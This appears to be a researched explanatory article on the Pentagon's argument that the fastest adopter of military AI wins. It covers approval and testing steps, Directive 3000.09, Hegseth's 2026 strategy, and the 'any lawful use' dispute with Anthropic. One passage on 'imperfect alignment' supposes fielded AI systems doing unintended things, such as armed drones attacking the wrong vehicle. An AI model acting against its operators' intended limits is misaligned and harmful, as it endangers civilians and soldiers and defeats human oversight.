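# Speed of Military AI Adoption as a Definition of Winning, and Its Use Against Limits on AI

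## What military adoption of AI means and who can slow it

Military adoption of artificial intelligence (AI) means putting AI into regular use in armed forces and intelligence agencies, with the training, data and procedures this requires. It is distinct from inventing or buying AI systems. A defense ministry can hold licenses for a model that no unit uses, and the country with the best laboratories may still have analysts who review drone footage by eye.

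This distinction matters in a US dispute over what it would mean to win an AI race, above all against China. One side says the leader is whoever has the best frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day). The other says the leader is the country whose forces adopt AI soonest and most widely, even if a rival's model is somewhat better. The speed-first view is the strict version of this second position, and holds that whoever adopts military AI fastest wins, so delay is usually a greater risk than error.

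The push for speed comes from the top of the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025). Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has stressed that the department historically deployed too little AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026). The department now has more than 300 AI projects in the works, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), which covers a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency.

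### Four meanings of speed

People who call for faster adoption may have any of four clocks in mind.

Speed of purchase is how soon after a model's release the government has a contract to use it. In June 2026, President Trump addressed this in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI to the national security agencies. He gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to rework their procurement so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. The stated aim was to close the gap between what the public can use and what the agencies' own staff can use.

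Speed of fielding is measured by the time from the contract to the day people in units have a working tool. The Pentagon showed how short this time can be in December 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced GenAI.mil, a platform built on Google's Gemini. Arroyo (2025) reports in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* that Hegseth opened it at once to all service members, civilian staff and contractors, and told them to make it part of their daily work immediately. Such an order sets the date of access, but how soon people work differently depends on training and habit.

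Speed of learning from use is how quickly a force finds out whether a tool works and then improves or drops it. This is the declared principle of Project Agincourt, which Hegseth created in September 2026 to speed up the use of autonomous and robotic systems and prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, project leaders Owen West and Max Strasiser wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems the Pentagon expands and which it cuts. This kind of learning requires someone to record how a system behaves in the field. The GAO surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI project, and KJZZ reports that three of them did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment.

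Speed of decision is the time a force in combat takes to act on something after seeing it. Annett and Giordano call it "operational velocity", and officers speak of the sensor-to-shooter cycle. The Pentagon expects AI to shorten that cycle and raise the tempo of operations, according to a revised targeting doctrine that it approved in April 2026 but did not publish. Bloomberg reviewed the text, and NDTV carries Bloomberg's report under the title *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

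Buying AI, deploying it, and using it to make faster decisions can proceed at very different speeds. A department may sign a contract in weeks and then wait months for permission to run the software on its network. It may give everyone a tool and never find out whether it helps. A unit can make faster decisions with an old, narrow system it knows well than with last month's frontier model, so the side with the newest system does not necessarily act first.

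### From contract to use, and who can say no

Suppose a US command wants a general-purpose language model to read surveillance reports and propose targets to a human officer. Several people, including some outside the government, can delay or refuse this. The steps in adopting a tool overlap in practice, and not every tool has to pass all of them.

The developer has the first chance to limit military use. Its usage policy states what customers may not use the model for, and it can decline a sale on that basis or build limits into the product. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fell out with the Pentagon in February 2026 over limits that included use in fully autonomous weapons, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A company that sells another company's model may also add its own filters or standing instructions. White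 House budget office rules may require it to disclose them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*, though those rules do not apply to national security systems.

How far the usage policy binds the government depends on the contract. Contracting officers negotiate with the vendor, using standard language from the Pentagon's office for pricing, contracting and acquisition policy. Either party can hold out over a term. The government may ask for an "any lawful use" clause, which would let it use the model for any legal purpose, whatever the developer's policy. In the White House memorandum, Trump ordered agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which US personnel depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. He also told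 agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though the requirement can be waived for up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that observers largely took this as a response to the fight with Anthropic.

After a contract is signed, the software still needs an authorization to operate, the security approval required to run on a government network. A designated official in the relevant service or agency grants it under the Pentagon chief information officer's policy. The approval covers only particular kinds of information. GenAI.mil opened with permission to handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, and a command that wanted to use the same model for classified surveillance reports would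 need a further approval. The present chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, has set similar conditions for AI services that help programmers write proprietary software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* lists them: explicit cybersecurity authorization, a contractual guarantee that government data will not train outside models, and the department's right to audit use.

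Test and evaluation means the formal trials, during development and in realistic operations, that the Pentagon uses to check a system before and after fielding. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, assigns responsibility for testing weapons with autonomous functions. The military service that wants the weapon carries out the tests, and the under secretary for research and engineering oversees those done during development. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office's staff Hegseth cut in 2025, oversees the standards for realistic operational tests. For major programs and others under the office's oversight, the director also approves the test plans and judges whether the systems have met the standard. For all other programs, oversight falls mainly to the service itself.

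The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) also issues guidance on testing AI in weapons, helps develop common test tools, and advises the secretary on the AI capabilities and cybersecurity of such weapons. The same office buys AI and spreads it across the department, so it both promotes the technology and advises on how to check it.

Military lawyers review whether a new weapon, in its intended use, complies with the law of war, and the department's general counsel coordinates on the legality of autonomous weapons that need approval from senior officials. A program that drafts memos needs no such review because it is not a weapon. The imagined targeting assistant is a harder case because it influences what others fire at but does not fire anything itself. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes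 treating the whole software-linked chain from detection to strike as a weapon system, which would require the Pentagon to change its definitions.

A commander can still choose not to use an AI tool, or to use only some of what it offers. Anduril, a US arms maker, markets its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises. Its chief executive said in 2023 that in the field the operator still makes the final decision on each target, according to Just Security. West and Strasiser want regional commanders to pick their own mix of autonomous systems, since the Pacific and Europe need different ones. A defense official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* placed responsibility for lawful use with the human operator and the chain of command, which includes the commander, "not within the software itself".

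Senior leaders can keep all these approval steps and still make it harder for officials to withhold approval. The Pentagon did this for counter-drone systems in a memorandum telling approving officials to treat delay as an operational risk. Anyone who denies a request must send written reasons to a joint task force, and if an official has not acted within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office. The CDAO must set up a single process to cut the time for authorizations to operate from months to days or weeks for systems that have already passed testing. Lawyers should generally finish their review within 10 days of getting the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. In its announcement, reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS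 Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the Pentagon adds that the memorandum does not authorize anyone to violate the law or compromise safety.

### Directive 3000.09

Defense Department Directive 3000.09 adds an approval step for autonomous weapons. Deputy Defense Secretary Ash Carter signed the first version in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved a revised one in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon selects its own targets while a person watches and can step in.

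The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" by a number or procedure. US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the setting in which the weapon is used. The testing requirements are more concrete. Trials must give enough confidence that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures, and that it finishes an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must break off or seek further input from the operator.

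On top of testing, most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree before formal development starts. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must agree again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. If the algorithms, mission, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially, an approved weapon must go through the approval process again.

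Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review. Neither do operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones against incoming objects, or weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or unarmed vehicles.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets requirements but does not prohibit any particular weapon system, according to Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of its 2023 revision (Breaking Defense, 2023). The 2012 version did not require a "human in the loop" either, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* reports that the phrase appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy at the time. The official who spoke to NOTUS nevertheless cited the directive to claim that a human operator has always been in the loop. That may well describe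 current practice. Just Security knows of no report that the US has fielded a fully autonomous weapon for attack, but it also knows of no official statement that the US has not.

The line between the categories is uncertain. An operator might send a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks. The formation looks like a "specific target group", which would make the use semi-autonomous. But if the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the original order still allows the drones to hunt them one by one.

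According to public reporting, the 2023 text is still in force. In June 2026 Trump gave the secretary 90 days to issue an update and ordered annual reviews, giving the directive its first fixed revision cycle. The deadline fell in early September. The Pentagon had released nothing by the end of that month, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, and no reissue has come to light since. The Senate Armed Services Committee has put the human-judgment standard into its draft of the 2027 defense bill, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would make the standard law, rather than a policy the secretary can rewrite.

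### From Project Maven to the 2026 strategy

- April 2017: Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up Project Maven to have software pick out objects in drone video, of which the military was collecting far more than its analysts could watch.
- June 2018: Google, one of Maven's contractors, decided after protests by its employees not to renew its contract.
- June 2018: the Pentagon founded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to spread AI beyond single projects.
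- February 2020: the defense secretary adopted five ethical principles, under which military AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.
- 2021: a Pentagon memo turned those principles into six tenets of "responsible AI", which officials treat as important guidance but not as binding rules.
- December 2021: Hicks ordered the creation of the CDAO, which opened in February 2022 and absorbed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center along with the department's main data and digital-service teams.
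- November 2023: the Pentagon published a data, analytics and AI adoption strategy, written by the CDAO, which the Department of the Air Force describes as a plan to speed up the adoption of advanced AI and keep an advantage in decisions.
- October 2024: President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, which Trump rescinded and replaced in June 2026.
- January 2026: Hegseth issued an AI strategy that commits the department to becoming an "AI-first" fighting force.

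## The case that the fastest adopter wins

Officials usually state the speed-first view as a slogan. The full argument, pieced together from their speeches, memos and the writings they draw on, has five steps.

1. AI will change how armed forces fight, and how they do everything else, from picking targets to writing contracts.
2. Rivals can obtain models roughly as good as the best American ones, whether they build, copy or steal them.
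3. A better model therefore gives no lasting lead, and advantage comes from how a force uses the models it has.
4. Use teaches lessons that a force cannot learn any other way, and those lessons compound, so whoever starts earlier pulls further ahead.
5. A force can usually correct an error, but it cannot recover the learning it missed while it waited. Delay therefore costs more than error.

Recent wars provide some evidence that AI is changing warfare. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran and used AI to synthesize intelligence, rank targets and build strike packages. Armed forces have also used AI in Ukraine, Gaza and Venezuela. It is harder to determine how much AI contributed to the results, and the number of targets struck is not enough to establish this.

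The expectation that rivals will catch up on AI models predates today's chatbots. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan panel of 15 technologists, executives, security professionals and academics, delivered its final report. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, its chair, Eric Schmidt, and its vice chair, Robert Work, who had earlier set up Project Maven, warned that AI was often open-source and "diffusing rapidly" and that America's military rivals were already integrating it. Five years later, in *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, Hegseth said that adversaries can read American papers and "distill" American models, which means training new models on their outputs. He said adversaries cannot copy America's open research culture, entrepreneurs, capital markets or two decades of combat data.

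The argument depends mainly on lessons compounding, as a made-up example shows. Two forces start with the same tool, and each round of use and correction makes it 5 percent more effective. One force completes a round every month, the other every three months. After two years, the first force's tool is about 3.2 times as effective as it was at the start, and the second's about 1.5 times. In this example, the length of the cycle matters far more than the quality of the first version. But if the faster force hurries its monthly rounds so much that each yields less than about 1.6 percent, the slower force ends up ahead.

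### The memorandum of January 9, 2026

Hegseth turned the argument into orders in a memorandum to the Pentagon's senior leaders and commanders, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He presented it three days later at SpaceX's launch site in Texas. DefenseScoop said the plans he announced there would drastically reshape how the Pentagon deploys AI safely.

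In the central paragraph, headed "Speed Wins", Hegseth writes that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future", "and therefore speed wins". This inference is hasty, because the fastest runner wins by definition only if the race has a finish line, and a race that goes on for the foreseeable future has none. The outcome of such a contest depends on how capable each side is on the day a war begins, and speed of adoption is one of several influences on that. Hegseth goes further and tells the department to manage cycle time and adoption rates as "decisive variables".

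Hegseth also writes that the US already leads its adversaries in integrating AI and must build on that lead. But in the speech he said that America had been running a "peacetime science fair" while its potential adversaries ran a wartime arms race. These accounts call for different amounts of risk, because a country that is ahead has more time for checking than one that is behind, unless its lead is shrinking fast. In the unclassified text, Hegseth cites no comparison of the two sides' adoption of AI.

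Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" are meant to show the new tempo.

| Area | Project | Stated purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warfighting | Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies find, test and scale new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Warfighting | Agent Network | AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, support battle management from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps that end in a strike |
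| Warfighting | Ender's Foundry | Faster AI simulation, with results passing between simulators, developers and operators |
| Intelligence | Open Arsenal | Technical intelligence becomes weapons "in hours not years" |
| Intelligence | Project Grant | Deterrence moves from static postures to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results" |
| Enterprise | GenAI.mil | Leading models reach three million military and civilian personnel, at all classification levels |
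| Enterprise | Enterprise Agents | A playbook for building and deploying agents quickly and securely in office work |

Each project has a single accountable leader. The deputy secretary and Emil Michael receive monthly progress updates, and users had to give a first demonstration within six months, by July 9. Every military department, combatant command and defense agency also had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow soon after. The CDAO ranks these projects "by speed and impact".

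The CDAO must define measures of deployment velocity and operational cycle time for the seven projects. Hegseth gave the office 30 days to define the velocity measures and said they would become benchmarks for programs across the department. A second set of measures covers how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions. Future funding is to depend principally on this second set, and exercises that do not meaningfully include AI face a budget review, so slow adoption can cost an office money.

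Hegseth orders no matching count of errors, near misses or withdrawn tools, at least in the unclassified text. The measure of mission impact could capture some of these, depending on how the CDAO defines it. Usage is much easier to count, but early figures from GenAI.mil show the limits of usage as a measure. Michael told reporters that more than 1.2 million of about 3 million people had used the platform by February 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI use*. They used it for research, documents, spreadsheets and job descriptions, which he called "a very basic level so far". Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, reported that in June the Pentagon claimed a 1,775 percent rise in AI use while adoption stood below half. Those numbers are high for a platform that opened in December, and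 the platform may save a great deal of clerical time, but its usage figures are weak evidence about who would win a war.

### What "imperfect alignment" can mean

In the Department of War memo, Hegseth writes that the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". This sentence, in the same paragraph as "speed wins", has drawn the most attention. Hegseth does not define alignment anywhere in the text.

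AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how far a system pursues the goals, and respects the limits, that its makers or users intend. If Hegseth is using the word this way, he is accepting that some fielded systems will do things nobody wanted. A chatbot that drafts memos might invent a citation, while a swarm of armed drones might attack the wrong vehicle.

In ordinary office use, "alignment" also means agreement among plans, policies and departments. Hegseth uses it that way elsewhere in the memo, when he calls the strategy "aligned with" the president's AI plan and orders that existing guidance align with his own directives. The speech also suggests this meaning, because he says that the risks of slowness outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment" right after complaining that staffing and committee cycles take months or years. On this reading, he is telling officials not to wait until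 every office agrees, which is unremarkable advice in a large bureaucracy.

Alignment could also mean the values that a developer trains into a model, such as a reluctance to help with violence. That reading fits less well, because later in the memo Hegseth refuses to accept models with "ideological 'tuning'" or with usage policies that restrict lawful military uses. He is therefore unlikely to be asking the department to tolerate that kind of misalignment.

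The surrounding words better support the office meaning, but people who work on AI will assume the technical one. A short definition would have settled which was meant. Even with a definition, the word "imperfect" would set no upper limit on what the department should tolerate, and the sentence would still cover all seven projects, from office agents to the kill chain.

### Where the idea comes from

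The view's academic precursor is adoption-capacity theory, which seeks to explain why some countries take up new ways of fighting and others do not. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who later led the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive, sets out the theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that a state adopting a military innovation needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organization that can absorb changes in recruiting, training and operations. States look for alternatives, such as alliances, when the price is too high, and fewer states adopt an innovation that would upend how their forces work.

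The theory suggests that buying AI is easier than reorganizing to use it. A chatbot subscription costs far less than an aircraft carrier, but rebuilding a headquarters around the chatbot means retraining staff, rewriting procedures and perhaps abolishing some jobs. Hegseth acknowledges this when he writes that an "AI-first" force has to redesign its workflows and concepts instead of adding AI to the old ones.

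Yet the theory sets out to explain whether a state adopts an innovation, with money and organizational capital as the causes, as a *Book Review* of the work points out. Horowitz also examines how the spread of an innovation affects the balance of power, but that does not amount to a rule that the fastest adopter wins. Scholars have disputed his measurements as well. In an exchange published by H-Diplo, critics objected that he had used the age of terrorist groups to measure their flexibility in adopting suicide bombing, and proposed size as a better proxy. If researchers disagree on how to measure readiness to adopt in past cases, there is little reason to expect a monthly velocity figure to measure it for AI.

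The NSCAI brought adoption to the center of US policy. It wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies "AI-ready" by 2025. Its *Foundations of Future Defense* said that China and Russia both expected AI to help them offset American military superiority. *AI and the Future of National Intelligence* judged that intelligence work stood to gain more from rapid adoption than any other national security mission, because the volume of data was threatening to overwhelm analysts. *AI and Warfare*, a clear forerunner of Hegseth's sentence about slowness, warned of "the risk of not pivoting fast enough" and urged senior officials to accept more uncertainty and risk in pursuing new technology.

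The commissioners drew a more limited conclusion from it. They expected advantage to depend on a military's data, algorithms, networks, weapons and operating concepts, and a force can be quick with some of these and poor at others. They wanted a human-centric way of fighting to remain the standard for the foreseeable future. They also worried that uneven adoption would make it harder for allies to fight together, a drawback of racing ahead that is missing from the slogan. Schmidt and Work named the shortage of skilled people as the government's greatest obstacle to buying, building and fielding AI, and waiving a test does not reduce that shortage.

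The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) says the bottleneck for AI is often its "limited and slow adoption" inside large organizations, not the supply of models. That passage covers the whole economy and uses health care as its example, but one of the remedies is military. The plan calls for the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence to keep updating their comparisons of how far the US, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI in their national security establishments, and to adjust their own programs accordingly. Those comparisons would help officials judge who is ahead in a race for adoption. The plan also calls for the Pentagon to list the workflows it could automate and, once it has successfully automated one, to make the change permanent as soon as practicable.

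Hegseth presents his strategy as aligned with this plan, and the two agree on the value of speed. But under the plan, US forces must "aggressively adopt" AI while also ensuring that their use of it is "secure and reliable". According to the plan, developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular output, and this unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use in defense. The plan therefore calls for research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness, so that the military can use AI more fully. It also proposes a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems. The plan attributes slow adoption by some organizations partly to complex regulation, but also to distrust of the technology and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards".

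Horowitz returned to the subject a month later with Radha Plumb, who had run the CDAO under Biden. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) argued that adoption will decide whether the American or the Chinese military wins the AI race, and that it was time to "push the go button", a view consistent with Hegseth's. They were responding to a reorganization that had placed the CDAO under the Pentagon's research office, previously its equal. They feared the move would add layers of approval and mark AI as a research project. Plumb was obviously attached to her old office, but both she and Horowitz wanted faster adoption.

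They nevertheless rejected the trade-off that Hegseth would announce five months later. They argued that setting fast adoption against responsible use is a "false dichotomy", and that officials who hold AI back out of worry about military use misunderstand the safeguards already in place, including human oversight and accountability. They saw those safeguards as a reason to go ahead. Their main example is a program to join up command and control across the services, in which operators worked directly with engineers. It went from widespread criticism to a minimum working capability in 18 months, and to global deployment six months after that. They call its tools "validated" and credit them with the accuracy and transparency that military use requires. They are former insiders describing a program the CDAO led, so their account should be discounted somewhat, but the program was fast by Pentagon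 standards. In February 2026 Horowitz wrote again about rapid adoption in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, this time with concern that international work on guardrails was floundering.

Michael comes closest to Hegseth's position. When the strategy came out, he said, "Speed defines victory in the AI era" (Collins, 2026, *Pete Hegseth Introduces War Department Strategy to Accelerate AI Adoption*). In practice he has been more discriminating. "We want guardrails", he told DefenseScoop in February, provided that developers tune them for military use and do not impose rules beyond the law. He added that the Pentagon encourages users to check what the AI has written. SecurityWeek reports him saying that the military is developing procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk. In grading autonomy by risk, he accepts that the balance between delay and error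 differs from one use to the next.

### Does the conclusion follow?

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that adoption matters, and a military that is years behind a capable rival may be in serious trouble. It does not follow that the fastest adopter wins, because a military that is only three months behind may be at little disadvantage if it picks better tools or trains its people more thoroughly.

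The slower side can also learn by watching the faster one. If models spread easily between countries, some of the lessons of using them will spread too, through captured equipment, published doctrine and the press. A late adopter can then avoid the pioneer's mistakes. A defender of speed can answer that the most valuable lessons are in people's habits and in classified data, which don't spread easily. That is probably true of staff work and less true of drones, which an enemy can capture. How much an early lead compounds depends on how much of the learning stays private, which nobody has measured.

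The belief that rivals will have comparable models is also somewhat at odds with Hegseth's insistence that the newest model reach his forces within 30 days of its public release. If small differences between models give no lasting edge, a lag of a few months should matter little. If those differences do matter, part of the advantage comes from invention. The belief and the deadline could both make sense if each new model gives a short lead that a force must use before it disappears, but Hegseth does not make that case.

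Some military writers doubt that the US needs more speed. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, agrees that the American problem is institutional and not technological, but argues that scarcity has pushed US adversaries into choices that produce more lethal forces than abundant Western procurement does. His evidence includes strike data on a Russian loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target. If he is right, the Pentagon most needs a better way to choose what to buy, and faster buying under the old habits would bring it more of the wrong things.

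The claim that delay costs more than error can be written as a comparison. Suppose a test takes *t* months, and each month of using the tool is worth *v*. The test lowers the chance of a serious failure from *p* to *q*, and such a failure would cost *L*. Waiting for the test is worthwhile when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *v* × *t*

Hegseth in effect asserts that the right-hand side is usually larger. That is plausible for GenAI.mil, since a faulty job description does little harm and someone can fix it the same day. For Agent Network, where AI may support the last steps before a strike, *L* can include the deaths of civilians or American soldiers, which no later update can repair. The same ranking of delay and error therefore can't hold for both projects. The value *v* is also uncertain, because an untested tool may be worth very little or do harm in every month of use.

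The comparison also assumes that tests cause delay. Some do, and some of the Pentagon's paperwork may add months and prevent nothing. But testers can work alongside the first users, which brings *t* close to zero, and a test can shorten the work that follows. *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes an analyst who asked how confident an operator can be that an AI system's results are useful and accurate, and whether the operator would need a second effort to check them before relying on the system for decisions. The article notes that the strategy does not discuss trust between machine and operator. If every user has to double-check the output, the department repeatedly loses time because the test was skipped, in small delays that no velocity measure will include.

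An argument against a safeguard therefore has to address how long that particular safeguard takes, what it catches, and whether something quicker would catch the same problems. Under Hegseth's memo, a monthly board can waive any requirement that is not in statute, but the memo includes no such test for choosing which ones to waive. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, told WashingtonExec (2026) that the strategy risks trading oversight for speed, and pointed out that it provides no compensating controls when the board grants a waiver.

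### The wartime reply

Defenders of speed can answer the demand for proof by arguing that peacetime incentives will always make the Pentagon wait too long. An official who approves a system that fails will face an inquiry, but one who delays a good system for two years faces no consequences, because nobody can name the soldiers it would have saved. Hegseth similarly describes the department's culture as so averse to failure that it never learns. On this view, officials should decide as if the country were at war, and whoever wants to wait should bear the burden of proof.

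Hegseth's orders tell officials to approach risk tradeoffs and "other subjective questions as if we were at war". Anyone who refuses a data request from the CDAO must justify the refusal to Michael within seven days. In the speech, Hegseth said that the department now treats barriers to data sharing, security approval, testing and contracting as operational risks. Since the strikes on Iran, the comparison to wartime is also more realistic than it was in January, and an analyst sorting targets now cannot use a tool that won't be certified until next year.

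Michael's favorite illustration is a Chinese hypersonic missile. He told DefenseScoop that the US would have 90 seconds to bring one down, and that human reactions may not be fast enough. This is a good argument for a machine that decides quickly, but it has no bearing on how quickly the Pentagon should buy one, since a military service could spend three years testing an interceptor that reacts in under a second. Operators would also have no time to correct a faulty interceptor in those 90 seconds.

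Putting the burden of proof on those who want to delay is reasonable when officials know little and can undo their mistakes. But if a system hits the wrong target one time in ten in a trial, those who want to wait have met that burden. War makes errors more harmful, as well as delays. A bad weapon that would be a procurement problem in peacetime may get the people who trust it killed in combat.

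## The demand for "any lawful use" and the case for developers' limits

A developer's usage policy can rule out a use of its model altogether, whereas slow testing only delays it. In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth writes in a passage on what "responsible AI" should mean that the Department of War must use models free of usage policies "that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days to add standard "any lawful use" language to every department contract for AI services.

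Hegseth does not explain how the demand for "any lawful use" follows from "speed wins", but the reasoning is easy to infer. His 30-day deadline for fielding new models leaves little time to negotiate. If every vendor sets its own forbidden uses and can revise them with each model, contracting officers have to renegotiate and commanders have to relearn the limits several times a year. One standard clause would save that time. And if advantage comes from learning by using AI, rivals may learn from uses that are forbidden to US forces. This argument is strong against long, shifting lists of restrictions but weaker against a couple of fixed exclusions, which is what the Pentagon ended up fighting over.

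### What became of the standard clause

The 180 days ran out on July 8, 2026. It is unclear whether the under secretary met the deadline or how any standard clause is worded. The Pentagon did issue standard AI contract language in October, in its templates for "unbiased" models. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the templates carry out Trump's 2025 order that the language models agencies buy be truthful and free of built-in ideology. John Tenaglia, the official who issued them, let each part of the department adapt the wording for its own purchases. Harper mentions no template language about lawful use. The Pentagon may have a separate, unpublished clause, or it may settle the point with each vendor.

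The closest public counterpart to the demand for "any lawful use" is a set of draft guidelines for civilian agencies from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys software for much of the federal government. Reuters' *US draws up strict AI guidelines amid Anthropic clash, FT reports* (2026) says that the draft would require companies to grant the government an irrevocable license to use their systems for all legal purposes, and that the Pentagon was considering similar measures. The GSA later revised its AI clause and took comments on it until August 3, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. Mondaq's legal commentary *When Commercial AI Meets Defense Data* still describes the GSA's rule as a proposal.

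An irrevocable license would stop a company from withdrawing its permission after a dispute. The model might still refuse a request that an officer has a legal right to make, because its behavior depends on its training.

The word "lawful" is also imprecise. The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does “all lawful use” of AI mean?* (2026) says that no one knows. The federation calls lawfulness a "legal floor" that does not settle whether safeguards for civil liberties or technical safety are adequate. In practice, the government's own lawyers make the first judgment, often about classified programs that few outsiders see. Directive 3000.09 does not prohibit any autonomous weapons, so a clause permitting every lawful use would cover a fully autonomous weapon that had passed the department's own review.

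### The negotiations with Anthropic

The Pentagon made this demand of Anthropic before Hegseth wrote his memo. The two sides agree on most of what happened next, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

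With those limits in force, the Pentagon's security agency cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received awards with the same ceiling. The office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025) says the awards are meant to speed up adoption. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models were the first of their kind on the military's classified networks.

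In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael traded emails and draft contract language for three months starting on December 4. Amodei maintained that Claude's training and testing did not make it safe for either use. In a January 15 email, he wrote that his proposals came from knowing how these models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing how the Pentagon conducted operations. He repeatedly offered to help the department move off Claude if it preferred another vendor.

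Both sides also argued in public. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for a hard line against abuses of AI within democracies. Hegseth, alluding to the Anthropic talks, said the department would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. By Heck's account, which the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He said nothing about the models being unsafe or insecure. But he said the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns, and that no vendor would ever hold a veto over the department.

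He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would immediately designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are inconsistent, because Anthropic would have to be both too dangerous to have in military systems and too important to do without.

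Amodei replied in a public statement on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit the use of its technology case by case. But he thought that AI could undermine democratic values in a narrow set of cases, and that today's technology could not handle some uses safely and reliably. He concluded that the company could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

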